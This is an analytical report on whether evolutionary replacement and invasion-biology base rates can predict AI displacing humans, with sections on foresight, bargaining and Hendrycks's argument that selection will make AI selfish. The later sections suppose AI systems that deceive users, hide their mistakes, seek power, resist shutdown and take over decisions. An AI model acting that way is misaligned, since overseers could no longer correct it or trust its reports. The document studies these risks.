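# Blind selection and agents that plan: what evolutionary replacement can tell us about AI

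## The argument from evolutionary replacement and the terms it needs

Competitive displacement occurs when an established group loses its place, numbers or control to a rival. It varies in degree, from a species losing part of its range to extinction. Since at least 2015, writers on artificial intelligence have used past cases of displacement to think about what advanced AI might do to humanity. They treat humans as the incumbent, the group that holds the place, resources or control when a rival arrives, and AI as the challenger, the newcomer that may displace the incumbent.

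People have drawn opposite lessons about AI from evolutionary replacement. Some conclude that AI may displace humans, because more capable newcomers have displaced incumbents before, as humans displaced other species. Others conclude that AI probably won't drive humans extinct, because most newcomers never do that to an incumbent. Both arguments use evolution as a guide, but for most of its history evolution acted on creatures that could not plan. Humans can plan, and advanced AI systems may be able to, so it is unclear how far either argument applies to them.

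### Two arguments from one record

The alarming argument usually goes by the name that Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gave it: the "second species" argument. Ngo's worry was that humanity might end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets the reasoning out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

Premise 1: Humans control the living world, and have driven other species extinct, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.

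Premise 2: If another "species" appears whose cognitive abilities exceed those of humans, humans will lose control over the future.

Premise 3: AI will become that species.

Conclusion: Humans will lose control over the future to AI, and the future will lose most of its value.

The reassuring argument has no standard wording. A fair version would be:

Premise 1: Newcomers keep arriving in established communities, and most of them never drive an incumbent extinct.

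Premise 2: AI is a newcomer of broadly this kind.

Conclusion: AI probably will not drive humans extinct.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the causes of extinction rather than counting newcomers. They write that environmental changes cause most extinctions, and that when one species drives another extinct, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by altering the conditions the other needs. They see none of these at work in current AI. They also deny that intelligence decides such contests. In the Late Devonian, several hundred million years ago, plants diversified quickly and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped cause a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

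The two conclusions do not contradict each other, because one is about control and the other is about extinction, and a group can lose control without going extinct. Gorillas, for example, still exist, but what happens to them depends on people. This is why the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy over more intelligent machines "the gorilla problem". Anyone who wants a probability therefore has to say whether it is for loss of control or for extinction.

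Both arguments also rest on a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in a chosen set of past cases, called the reference class. Here the choice of reference class largely determines the rate, even when the arithmetic is correct. Displacement looks close to the rule among species that stood in the way of human land use, while extinction of an incumbent looks unusual across all the cases in which a newcomer settled in a habitat.

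The reference class behind the alarming argument contains only one challenger, humans. Richards and colleagues know of no nonhuman species that wiped out a less intelligent one. All the exterminations in the class are therefore the work of one species, which is weak evidence for a general rule about more intelligent newcomers. AI Impacts adds other objections. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any clear sense. A calculator is better at arithmetic than every human but does not dominate anyone. Human dominance may also owe less to individual brains than to the ability to store and pass on knowledge through culture. The point about culture does not seem to remove the worry, since AI systems can store and share knowledge too, but the other two objections show that the argument needs a much more precise definition of "more capable".

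Defenders of the argument from evolutionary replacement mostly recognize its limits. Carlsmith (2024) reduces it to one premise, that AI would be like a second and more powerful advanced species. He concedes that this is "very far from airtight logic" but values it as an intuition pump. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* relies even less on the species comparison. It argues separately that AI systems will be much more intelligent than humans, will pursue large-scale goals of their own, and will by default have goals that conflict with human ones. Those claims need evidence about AI, which the record of animal extinctions cannot supply.

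### How selection works, and in what sense it is blind

A base rate is a good guide to a new case only if the process that produced the past cases also operates in the new one. In nature, natural selection is a large part of that process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the three principles that the biologist Richard Lewontin stated in 1970: individuals in a population differ; individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes the common core of such lists as the combination of variation, heredity and fitness differences, where fitness roughly means success in leaving offspring.

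Darwin's own example was a pack of wolves in which a few have longer legs, run faster, catch more prey and so leave more long-legged young. Some invented numbers show how far a small advantage can go. Suppose that 1% of the wolves have long legs, that each cub takes after one parent, and that long-legged wolves leave 11 surviving cubs for every 10 that short-legged wolves leave. If p is the long-legged share in one generation, the share in the next is

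p′ = 1.1p / (1.1p + 1.0(1 − p))

With p at 0.01, this gives 0.011 / 1.001, or about 1.1%, a change too small for an observer to notice. The share is 2.6% after 10 generations, about 10% after 25, 54% after 50, and above 99% after 100. By then the short-legged wolves have almost disappeared, even though no wolf did anything except hunt and breed.

Each step of the calculation uses only the present share and the present difference in offspring. In this sense the process is blind selection, which is change through differences in survival and reproduction, with nothing in the process predicting outcomes. Richard Dawkins made the image famous in *The Blind Watchmaker*, where he wrote that natural selection "does not see ahead, does not plan consequences, has no purpose in view". Replying to a student who had quoted that line, Harnad (1997) added in *Re: "The Blind Watchmaker"* that nobody needs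 to select the successful reproducers, because being selected is the same thing as reproducing successfully.

The web essay *Evolution sees* rejects the image as a mischaracterisation of the evolutionary process. Some products of evolution can see ahead, and their choices then affect which organisms breed. A dog breeder who keeps the gentlest puppies, for example, is aiming for an outcome. But that is a reason to distinguish the breeder's choices from blind selection, as the definition above already does.

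Under blind selection, the incumbent can respond only through further selection. If a short-legged wolf happens to have a keener nose, and the nose helps enough, keen noses will spread by the same process and at a similar pace. A change that reduces the challenger's advantage is a counter-adaptation. Counter-adaptations can also come from learning or planning, but an evolved one depends on a helpful variant arising by chance, and by generation 50 in the example, far fewer short-legged wolves are left in which it could arise.

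An advantage does not always lead to a takeover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes populations in which each type does better when it is rare. If long legs had lost their advantage as they became common, say because fast wolves began to compete for the same fast prey, their share could have settled at one half. The wolves also belong to one species. Two rival species may eat different food or live in different places, so evidence that a trait spreads within a species does not by itself show that one species will eliminate another. Much of the reassuring argument's strength comes from this difference between the spread of a trait and the loss of a species.

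### What foresight is, and what it is not

Foresight means choosing an act because of its predicted results, including results never yet experienced. Much animal behaviour prepares for the future without foresight. *The evolution of foresight* (Suddendorf and Corballis, 2007) gives the example of a hibernating animal that hoards food before its first winter. The animal need not predict anything, because it can have inherited the behaviour from ancestors that left more young by hoarding. Learning goes further, because it lets an individual adjust within its own lifetime. An animal that has often heard a sound just before food arrives will salivate at the sound, but it is still responding to a present signal on the basis of past experience.

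Suddendorf and Corballis credit an animal with foresight only if it voluntarily acts to solve a problem it does not have yet, so finding food while hungry does not count. The observer must also rule out chance, instinct and learned responses. They exclude planning from general knowledge too, because their real interest is "mental time travel", the ability to imagine particular future episodes. That last exclusion is too strict for a contest between challenger and incumbent. A system that worked out from general facts that it would someday need a second power supply, and arranged for one, would have all the foresight that matters in such a contest, whether or not it imagined the scene or experienced anything.

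Foresight is separate from intelligence. The clearest evidence is the case of the English musician Clive Wearing, which Thomas Suddendorf described to Bhattacharya (2023) in *The human mind is a virtual time machine*. An infection damaged Wearing's brain so badly that he can follow events only over seconds. He remains lucid and intelligent but cannot plan for the weekend. An AI system might likewise answer hard questions yet do nothing to prepare for next month.

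It is also separate from the wish to displace anyone. Suddendorf's example of foresight gone wrong is Thomas Midgley Jr., the inventor who put lead into petrol and chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators. Midgley planned carefully for smoother engines but did not foresee the poisoned air or the damaged ozone layer. He caused harm on that scale without any hostile aim, and the Late Devonian plants had no aims at all.

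Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) distinguishes two ways an AI could come to have a hostile or self-serving aim. The first is selection among competing systems, which could produce selfish ones without any system planning it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, think AI could eventually displace humanity this way. The second is reasoning, in which a system with some other goal could conclude that it has to keep existing to achieve that goal. Only this second route requires foresight, and Quillette considers it the weaker of the two because it depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related.

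When the other side can think, the most important kind of foresight is what the philosopher Simon Goldstein calls strategic reasoning, which means predicting what other agents will decide and using those predictions in one's own plans. Strategic deception is a special case, in which one agent misleads another because it predicts how the other will react to the truth. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) lists three features that a dangerous system would need together: strategic reasoning, goals that conflict with human ones, and a human level of power. A system could have any one of these without the other two.

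### The four pairings

Either side in a contest may have foresight or lack it, which gives four pairings.

| | The incumbent does not plan | The incumbent plans |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger does not plan | Neither side plans: Late Devonian plants and the animals that died out as the atmosphere changed | Only the incumbent plans: the COVID-19 virus and the humans who met it with quarantines and lockdowns |
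| The challenger plans | Only the challenger plans: humans and the species they drove extinct | Both plan: two states in dispute over the same territory |

The virus is an imperfect example, since it never seemed likely to replace humanity. But it does show how planning against a rival that can't plan can go. Hendrycks and colleagues note that quarantines and lockdowns caused a global recession and still could not stop the disease from killing millions.

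In nearly every case in the evolutionary record, neither side plans. Suddendorf and Corballis reviewed the animal research up to 2007 and found no convincing evidence of mental time travel outside humans. Later work weakens that conclusion slightly. Chimpanzees may carry a rock a hundred yards to crack nuts somewhere else, and crows in experiments can pick a tool for a problem they will face a few minutes later. But Suddendorf told Bhattacharya that nobody had observed either species making even a simple contingency plan, and these abilities fall far short of planning a campaign against a rival species. It seems safe to treat both sides as unable to plan for the hundreds of millions of years before humans.

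The human lineage is the exception. Undark's *The Power of Pondering the Future* (2022), a review of a book by Suddendorf, Jonathan Redshaw and Adam Bulley, reports evidence that most members of the lineage could think ahead, since at least *Homo erectus*. If so, both sides could plan to some degree when modern humans replaced the Neanderthals, and that replacement is more like a dispute between states than the spread of Devonian plants.

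Humans are the incumbents and they plan, so how to classify the AI case depends on facts about AI. Goldstein already counted some existing AI systems as capable planners, and if their successors plan against human interests, both sides plan. If AI systems instead spread only because firms keep copying whatever sells, without any system pursuing that result, only humans plan. AI might also become so much stronger that human plans stop mattering, and the contest would then resemble those in which humans exterminated animals. Goldstein grants that his analysis would no longer apply at that point, just as it does not apply to a person stepping on an ant-hill.

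The alarming argument takes its evidence from cases in which only the challenger planned, while the reassuring argument takes most of its evidence from cases in which nobody planned. If both sides plan in the AI case, each argument needs a correction before we can learn much about AI from it.

### Why the direction of the correction is unclear

Foresight may not simply make challengers more dangerous, because incumbents can have it too. In a 2015 talk quoted by AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom credited both humans and AI with this ability. Asked, in effect, why humans could not just switch a dangerous AI off, he pointed out that chimpanzees and Neanderthals never managed to switch humanity off, because "we can anticipate threats and plan around them". He added that a superintelligent agent could do the same, and do it much better. A challenger that plans may be more likely to displace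 the incumbent, since it can wait or take an indirect route. But people may reduce that chance by acting on a danger before it has hurt anyone, which a short-legged wolf could not do. Bostrom's argument depends on the AI planning "much better" than humans, and the size of that gap is an open question.

Even the direction of each effect is less certain than this suggests. A challenger that can plan may see that it needs the incumbent. Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on humans for energy, chips and upkeep, and that a superintelligence would presumably notice this and try to preserve humans. This argument has force only while the dependence lasts, and they accept that a fully automated supply chain would change the answer. An incumbent that can plan may also make things worse by striking first at a rival it might have lived with. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*,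 traces both preventive wars and preemptive attacks to rivals' difficulty in committing to a deal.

Two planners can also make deals, which two plant species cannot. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* illustrates this idea, from the political scientist James Fearon, with two imaginary countries. Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville in a war. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting. Strongland can then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from war, and Weakville 20 − 10 = 10. Any peaceful split that gives Strongland more than 70 and less than 90 leaves both better off than fighting. Goldstein applies the same model to AI and humanity and finds several ways the bargain could fail: the sides may misjudge each other's strength, AI's power may grow until it has no reason to keep to the old terms, and the two may share too few landmarks, such as cities or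 borders, to agree on limits.

A successful bargain may still be bad for the incumbent. If Weakville held the whole prize to begin with, it loses more than 70 of its 100 in the peaceful split, even though it avoids war and extinction. Bargaining between humans and AI could therefore make extinction less likely while doing much less to prevent displacement, so the two outcomes need separate estimates throughout.

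This report starts with the cases in which neither side could plan, because only those are numerous. It then examines whether blind selection, human breeders or the systems' own plans shape AI, because the answer determines how far those cases apply. Next, it estimates separately what planning adds for the challenger and for the incumbent, and then models a contest in which both plan. It checks the model against human societies that met stronger rivals and against the conduct of AI systems and their developers in 2025 and 2026. A numerical estimate of the result is reasonable only after these steps.

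## Counting what happened when neither side could plan

Biological invasions are probably the largest well-documented set of cases in which neither side plans. An invasion begins when people carry a species outside its natural range, on purpose or by accident. The newcomer, which ecologists call an alien species, is the challenger, and the native species it meets are the incumbents. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) count more than 37,000 established alien species worldwide in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, which they wrote for IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews the science of biodiversity. They estimate that about 200 more arrive each year.

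People did play a part in these cases. They chose many alien species for their usefulness and released some of them repeatedly, which must have helped those species succeed. They also saved some native species by eradicating the invader. But people who shipped gamebirds abroad wanted to hunt them, not to displace other birds, and the gamebirds weren't planning anything. The count excludes the replacement of the Neanderthals because both sides could probably plan to some degree.

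### From arrival to harm

For an alien species to spread, people must first transport it, and it must then get loose and found a self-sustaining population. The best-known estimate of the odds is the tens rule, which the ecologist Mark Williamson proposed in the 1980s and restated with Alastair Fitter in 1996. Under this rule, about 10% of species get through each step. If people carried 1,000 species abroad, 100 would get loose, 10 would establish themselves and 1 would become a pest. Williamson allowed a range of 5% to 20% at each step.

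The rule has little support. Jeschke and Pyšek write in *Tens Rule* that nobody derived the 10% from a model, and that its proponents picked the number because they thought most alien species fail. They compared the rule with 102 tests from 65 publications. On average, more than 40% of introduced species (those that had escaped into the wild) established themselves, and more than 30% of established species spread. About one in four established species did significant harm to nature, the economy or human health, where the rule predicts one in ten. Among all introduced species, about 16% did such harm, where the rule predicts 1%.

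These averages are slightly inconsistent. If 40% of introduced species establish themselves and a quarter of those do harm, then 10% of introduced species should do harm, but the average given is 16%. This is probably because the figure for each step comes from different studies, covering different species and places. Multiplying averages along the chain is likely to produce errors of about this size.

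Vertebrates succeed much more often than other groups. Jeschke and Pyšek put their average success at 51% per step, against 24% for plants and 23% for invertebrates. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) had already reported similar rates, after examining all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. About half of the species that people introduced to the other continent established themselves, and about half of those spread. Mammals do best. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, found that 79% of introduced mammals established themselves and 63% of those became invasive, or about half of all introduced mammals. For birds the figures were 50% and 34%, so 17% of introduced birds became invasive. The tens rule predicts 1% for both groups.

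But Jeschke and Strayer also found that people had introduced only about 5% of the native vertebrates to the other continent. Of 1,000 native species, about 50 were introduced, 25 established themselves and 12 or 13 spread. The chance of spreading is therefore about 25% for a species that has been introduced, but just over 1% for a native species picked at random.

The ecologist Daniel Simberloff and his co-authors object that studies like these miss many failures, because nobody reports most failed introductions. Suppose a study lists 100 introduced species, 50 of which established themselves. The success rate appears to be 50%, but if another 400 species arrived and died out unnoticed, the true rate is 10%, as the tens rule predicts. Jeschke and Pyšek accept that reliable records of failure are hard to find, but note that they are best for mammals and birds. So the high rates for those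 two groups are probably more trustworthy than the rates for insects, whose failed arrivals leave almost no trace.

Time and area matter too. The longer people keep shipping a species somewhere, the more chances it gets, and it is more likely to find a suitable home in the United States than in Liechtenstein. The success rate also depends on whether researchers count species or attempts. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* cites 1,466 attempts to introduce birds, of which 744 (51%) failed. If each attempt independently had a 51% chance of failing, a species released three times would have only a 13% chance of failing every time. Some species hardly need the extra chances. In 1905 five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague, and in less than three decades their descendants had spread across Europe.

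### From harm to extinction

Of the 37,000 established alien species, Roy and colleagues found evidence of harm for about 3,500, or just under 10%. That is well below Jeschke and Pyšek's one in four. A large part of the gap probably comes from species that nobody has studied, since Roy and colleagues counted a species as harmful only if someone had documented damage. The share with documented harm is 6% for plants, 14% for vertebrates and 22% for invertebrates.

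Extinction is rarer. Roy and colleagues report that at least 218 alien species have caused 1,215 documented local extinctions, in which a native species vanishes from one area but may survive elsewhere. Global extinctions are rarer still, but Roy and colleagues report that invaders contributed to 60% of those recorded for animals and plants, and were the only cause in 16%. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* gives a lower share, about a third, listing invaders among the causes for 261 of 782 extinct animals and 39 of 153 extinct plants. The two shares must be based on different sets of extinctions, possibly because one includes species with no recorded cause of extinction and the other doesn't.

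Roy and colleagues report that 90% of the global extinctions in which invaders were a major cause happened on islands. Jeschke found no significant relationship between the size of an island or continent and the success of mammals and birds that people brought to it, so island species seem to be vulnerable at the last step, rather than because islands are easier to invade. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* describes species found only on islands as the most vulnerable, because they have little experience of mammalian predators or plant-eaters and nowhere to escape to.

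The way an invader harms natives also makes a large difference. Competition is one of the commonest kinds of harm, accounting for 24% of the documented cases in which aliens harm native species, against 18% for predation. Yet competitors rarely finish a species off. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* links invaders to the loss of 82 bird species and 70 subspecies since 1500, and breaks down what the invaders did:

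| What the invader did | Extinct birds affected, species and subspecies together |
|---|---|
| Preyed on them | 117 |
| Degraded their habitat | 31 |
| Spread disease | 29 |
| Competed with them | 6 |

The numbers add up to more than 152 because some birds suffered in more than one way. Plants fit the same pattern. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* finds no conclusive case in which alien plants alone drove a native plant extinct, although they are listed among the causes of five extinctions.

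A plausible reason for the difference is that a competitor leaves the native whatever food or space it can't use, while a predator kills the native itself. If the predator has other food, it can keep killing the native even after the native has become rare. For example, a rat that lives mostly on seeds will still eat the last clutch of eggs if it finds them.

The low count of extinctions caused by competitors may be partly because too little time has passed, though. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* models invaders that have escaped their natural enemies and are replenished by new arrivals. Such invaders can eventually eliminate similar native species from an area, but only after a long, gradual shift in the numbers of each. A survey taken during that shift would show plenty of competition and few extinctions, which is roughly what the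 surveys show.

Attributing an extinction to one cause is also hard. On Mauritius, native geckos disappeared from places that the larger Madagascar day gecko had colonised, in less than 12 years according to local residents. *Ecological Effects of the Invasive Giant Madagascar Day Gecko* leaves open whether the newcomer ate the natives or drove them from their food. Even the textbook case of foxes and cats in Australia is disputed. *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* accepts that the extinctions may have clustered among mammals of the size these predators hunt, and calls this the most compelling evidence that foxes and cats were responsible. But it also finds that a well-known comparison of alien and native predators depended on four Australian baiting studies with no data on the predators. The ranking of predators above competitors is probably right, given how large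 the gap is among birds, but the exact shares are less certain.

### Does one species ever wipe out another?

Richards and colleagues list three routes to extinction that we can test with these data: competition, over-consumption and altered conditions. They also deny that one species drives another extinct through a battle for dominance. The bird data strongly support this claim, since competition figures in only 6 of 152 losses.

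But their list omits disease, which contributed to 29 of the same losses. Stretching the third route to include epidemics would make it cover almost anything. The omission matters for their wider argument that AI's dependence on people makes cooperation more likely than conflict. A pathogen depends completely on its hosts, but it can still help exterminate one host species if it also lives in another that survives the infection. So when neither side plans, the challenger's dependence on the incumbent protects the incumbent only while the challenger has no alternative.

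They also remark that they know of no nonhuman species that wiped out a less intelligent one. Roy and colleagues attribute the extinction of two species of rice rat in the Galápagos Islands solely to the black rat, and that of the Guam flycatcher to the brown tree snake. The snake is probably no more intelligent than the flycatcher, and the rats may be about equally intelligent. But *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* finds that rats, cats, pigs, and the weasel and mongoose families account for most of the variation in island losses of threatened vertebrates. At least one of those mammals has probably exterminated a less intelligent reptile or bird.

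The remark therefore looks too strong, even allowing that people carried the killers to the islands. Richards and colleagues' broader point still holds. A rat's success on an island seems to owe more to its broad diet and to prey that had never met a rat than to its intelligence. The invasion record is therefore hardly any help to someone arguing from evolution to AI about what extra intelligence adds. It mostly shows what happens when a newcomer has an advantage that the natives can't counter.

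### How native species respond

Native prey often do not respond to a new predator at first. Ecologists call prey naive when it fails to recognise the predator as dangerous. A bird whose ancestors never met a tree snake may keep nesting within its reach and show no alarm when it approaches. Learning is little help if the first meeting is fatal. Selection can help only if some birds already nest out of reach or are more nervous than the rest, and enough of them survive to breed.

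Where natives survive the first contact, selection can be fast. In Florida the native green anole, a small lizard, shares its trees with the brown anole, an invader from Cuba. In 1995 researchers released brown anoles on some small islands in a Florida lagoon, and the natives there soon moved to higher perches. In 2010 Yoel Stuart and colleagues compared green anoles on six islands that brown anoles had reached with those on five islands that they had not. They reported in *Rapid Evolution of a Native Species Following Invasion by a Congener* (2014) that the natives on invaded islands had larger toepads with more sticky scales, which help a lizard hold on to thin, smooth branches. The difference persisted when the researchers raised young from both kinds of island under the same conditions, so the lizards had inherited it.

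The change took about 20 generations, or 15 years. Stuart compared it to the average American man growing from 5 feet 9 inches to 6 feet 4 inches over the same number of generations.

Australian black snakes are a second case. They eat frogs, and the cane toads that people brought to Australia in 1935 are poisonous enough to kill them. In *An Invasive Species Induces Rapid Adaptive Change in a Native Predator* (2006), Ben Phillips and Richard Shine compared snakes from areas with and without toads. Snakes from toad areas tolerated more of the poison and were less willing to eat toads. Phillips and Shine then tested whether snakes could acquire these traits within their own lifetimes. Inexperienced snakes did not learn to avoid toads, and repeated small doses of the poison did not increase resistance. These results suggest that the traits evolved, in fewer than 23 snake generations.

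Both studies describe species that lasted long enough for someone to study them, so they are weak evidence of how often a counter-adaptation arrives in time. A counter-adaptation can also succeed without reversing the displacement. The green anole survived, but it gave up the lower perches to the newcomer and moved higher in the trees, and its counter-adaptation made it better suited to living there.

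The number of generations matters most for humans. At 25 years each, 20 human generations take 500 years. AI developers release new systems every few months, so an evolved human response would come far too late to affect the outcome. Any effective human counter-adaptation to AI will have to come from learning or planning. The evolutionary record therefore makes the human position look worse than it is, because the black snake could respond only by evolving.

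### One set of records, many rates

The same invasion records can yield almost any base rate, depending on the denominator. The rows below estimate how often a newcomer causes an extinction, starting from the 218 alien species and 1,215 local extinctions that Roy and colleagues report. Two of the rows need an extra assumption. The first row assumes that 40% of introduced species establish themselves, the lower end of Jeschke and Pyšek's average, so 37,000 established species imply 92,500 introduced ones. The fourth row assumes, purely for illustration, that each established alien meets 100 native species.

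| The rate is a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All introduced alien species | 218 / 92,500 | 0.2% |
| Established alien species | 218 / 37,000 | 0.6% |
| Established alien species with documented harm | 218 / 3,500 | 6% |
| Meetings between an alien and a native species | 1,215 / 3,700,000 | 0.03% |
| Recorded global extinctions | Share involving an invader, from Roy and colleagues | 60% |

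The highest rate is about 2,000 times the lowest, though the arithmetic is correct. The 60% is the easiest to misuse. It is the share of past extinctions in which an invader had a part, not the chance that a new invader will cause one, just as the share of drowned people who were swimming isn't the risk of drowning on a swim.

The choice among the first three rows depends on how far AI has already come. People use AI systems all over the world, so it seems wrong to include species that died out on arrival in the denominator, and the 0.6% for established species looks like a better starting point. Someone who thinks AI is already doing serious harm might prefer the 6%. That choice deserves some suspicion, because it multiplies the answer by ten and because harm to a native species is very different from harm caused by a software product.

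All three rows also count an alien species as a success if it eliminated any native species anywhere. Humans are one particular incumbent, so the fourth row is closer to what we need because it estimates how often a given native loses to a given newcomer. Nobody has counted the meetings, though, and the 100 is a guess. A random meeting is also a poor model of the AI case, because most alien plants don't interact with most native beetles, whereas developers build AI systems specifically to do what people do. The geckos on Mauritius lost to a close relative with similar habits, and natives surely lose more often in pairs like that than in the average pair.

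The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as one newcomer. If AI as a whole is a single arrival, the chance that it causes an extinction is 0.6%. If each new system is a separate arrival with an independent 0.6% chance, the chance that at least one of the first 100 causes an extinction is 1 − 0.994^100, or about 45%. Successive AI systems are far from independent, since developers build each one on the last and watch what it does, so the 45% is not a forecast.

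Even with a carefully chosen denominator, the outcome still depends on the place. The sea walnut, a comb jelly that depletes the plankton anchovies eat, helped cause the collapse of anchovy populations in the Black Sea but had no such effect in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea. If one species can have such different effects in four seas, an average over thousands of species is a weak guide to any one contest.

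### Extinction or loss of dominance

The alarming argument is about control, so loss of dominance is a much better outcome to count than extinction. It is also far more common. On more than a quarter of islands, alien plant species now outnumber native ones, even though there is no conclusive case of alien plants alone driving a native plant extinct. Dominant species may also be especially likely to lose their position. *Effects of the Invasive Common Myna (Acridotheres tristis) on Nest Site Competition* reports that invaders replace dominant native species more often than rare ones. Humans are a dominant species, so on this evidence their numbers and worldwide range may protect them from extinction but not from losing that dominance.

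The extinction figures do suit the narrower question of whether AI will kill everyone. Humans resemble a widespread mainland species far more than a bird confined to one island, which should lower an estimate based on island extinctions. But mainland species often survive because the invader has not reached every part of their range, and AI systems already operate almost everywhere that people do. If an AI system became able to kill people wherever it operated, they could have as little refuge on Earth as the birds had on Guam.

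No comparable count exists for loss of dominance. The nearest substitute is the share of established alien species that do harm, which is between one in ten in the global records and one in four in Jeschke and Pyšek's average. That share probably overstates the rate of displacement, since an alien can do damage without taking a native's place. It also has the same weakness as the extinction rates, because an alien is counted if it harms any native anywhere. Ecologists also measure dominance by how common a species is, while the worry about AI is about who makes the decisions. People could lose that kind of control while their numbers were still growing, which a count of animals and plants would not show.

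## Deciding whether AI is shaped by selection, by breeding or by its own plans

Rats and weeds got their traits mostly from blind selection, and they spread without planning to. How far their record applies to AI depends on where AI systems get their traits. If AI systems spread as weeds do, the record is a reasonable starting point, although humans, unlike native plants, can plan a response. If developers choose the traits, farm animals are a better comparison. If an AI system works out for itself what to do and how people will react, neither comparison fits. Since 2023 a few philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued about whether AI is more like weeds or farm animals, but they have said much less about systems that plan.

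### The argument that selection will make AI selfish

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will produce AI systems that act against human interests, even if no developer sets out to build one. The argument has five steps:

1. Variation: many AI systems will exist at once, with different goals, different pictures of the world and different abilities to plan.
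2. Retention: new systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify and imitate what already exists. Even a system trained from scratch reuses older designs and data.
3. Differential fitness: some systems will spread more than others, as firms and governments adopt whatever works best.
4. Selfishness: the traits that help a system spread will include harmful ones, such as deceiving users, seeking power and resisting shutdown.
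5. Loss of control: systems with these traits will take over more and more decisions, including the design of their successors, until people can no longer correct them.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and AI development seems to meet them easily. Web browsers also meet them, and Hendrycks uses browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Chrome spread and its rivals imitated it, while Internet Explorer died out because it was slow and failed on many websites. Selection here favoured the product that served its users better. Steps 1 to 3 could therefore be true of AI while AI systems became steadily more helpful, so the argument depends on step 4.

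Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without any plan, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both of them. He gives two AI examples. A system so entangled in a firm's daily work that switching it off would be costly will probably last longer than one that is easy to switch off. An agent that merely avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, so it should sometimes perform better.

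The entangled system is the more convincing example because it can survive without anyone intending harm. The lawbreaking agent has an advantage only if its extra profits exceed its losses from fines and departing customers, and how often that happens depends on the country and the industry.

Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which splits the change in the average of a trait into two parts:

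Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is a system's number of successors, and a bar marks an average. The first part is positive when systems with more of the trait have more successors. The second part covers any difference in the trait between a system and its successors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 out of 10 AI models hide their mistakes. Customers like models that seem never to make mistakes, so these two have 2 successors each, while the other eight average 0.75 each, for a total of 10. If every successor is a faithful copy, the share that hides mistakes rises from 20% to 40%. But if developers retrain half of the four successors that hide mistakes so that they stop doing so, the share stays at 20%, because the first part of the equation is +0.2 and the second is −0.2.

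The equation is the same whether customers, developers or the natural environment determine which systems have successors. Under it, step 4 depends on whether harmful traits help a system succeed and whether anyone notices and corrects them.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already works against safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could inspect. Later systems taught themselves, and developers often discovered their abilities only after release. This history shows that developers understand their products less well than they used to, but not that the products became more selfish. For example, AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess by playing against itself, is much harder to inspect than Deep Blue, but nobody has found it harder to switch off.

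### Why breeding is different from blind selection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI undergoes natural selection in a minimal sense, which covers dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild, but then predicts selfishness, which they say we should expect only from blind selection. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the biology, but think the difference is essential for predicting which traits AI will have.

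To make the point precise they use an idea from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space", which has a dimension for each feature that can make its evolution more or less typical. One dimension is how faithfully the members copy themselves. Another is whether success depends on a member's own qualities or on luck. Bacteria and antelopes lie near the typical end. Most computer viruses lie further out, because they multiply without mutating. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is a long way from the typical case, mainly for these reasons:

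| Dimension | Typical Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and recombination | Trial and error, plus changes that engineers expect to help |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| Size of each change | Usually small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| What decides success | Survival and reproduction in the wild | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

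The last row matters most to them. The more that intelligent agents direct a process, the less Darwinian it is, and the weaker the case for expecting selfish results. Their main example is dogs. In many breeds, people have killed the dogs that attacked humans or kept those dogs from breeding, so meekness spread. One could say that a cocker spaniel's genes cunningly use floppy ears to manipulate people, but this adds nothing, since we already know that people like floppy ears.

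Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. But domesticated systems can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

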